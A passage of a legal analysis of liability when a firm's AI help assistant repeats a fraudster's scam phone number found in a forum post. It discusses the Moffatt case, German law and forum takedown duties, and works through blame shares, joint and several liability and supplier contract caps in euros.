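The fraudster is clearly liable but may be impossible to find. Of the other parties, the printer-help firm is the most realistic one to sue. *Moffatt* supports a claim against it, because the firm offered the assistant and the user reasonably relied on the answer. But a Canadian tribunal's decision does not bind a German court, and German law generally imposes no liability for bad advice unless a contract, a wrongful act or another legal rule creates it. A user who pays for the assistant therefore has a better claim than one who uses it for free. The Munich judgment offers little help, because the answer did not damage the user's reputation. The Product Liability Directive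 does not help much either, because the loss is purely financial.

The result could be different if any of these parties had known about the problem. If another victim had reported the number to the firm a week earlier, the firm could no longer say that it had no reason to doubt the number. If that victim had also reported the post to the forum, the forum would have had to remove it promptly or lose its protection. The search supplier's position would also be weaker if it had kept returning the post after receiving a report.

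Suppose a court then assigned 70% of the blame to the fraudster, 20% to the firm and 10% to the forum. If each paid only its own share and the fraudster had disappeared, the user would recover €240 of the €800. Under joint and several liability, the user could collect the full €800 from the firm. The firm could then recover €80 from the forum, but it would bear the fraudster's €560 share as well as its own €160.

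The firm could survive one such claim, but the same post may mislead many people. If 100 users lost €800 each and the firm had to compensate all of them, it would owe €80,000. Suppose it had paid €1,200 for search and €6,000 for the model over the past year, and each contract limited the supplier's liability to the amount paid. If both suppliers had broken their contracts, the firm could recover at most €7,200 and would have to pay the other €72,800 itself. If neither had, it would recover nothing. An uninsured firm might then go bankrupt, and the users would bear most of the loss even though a court had found the firm responsible.
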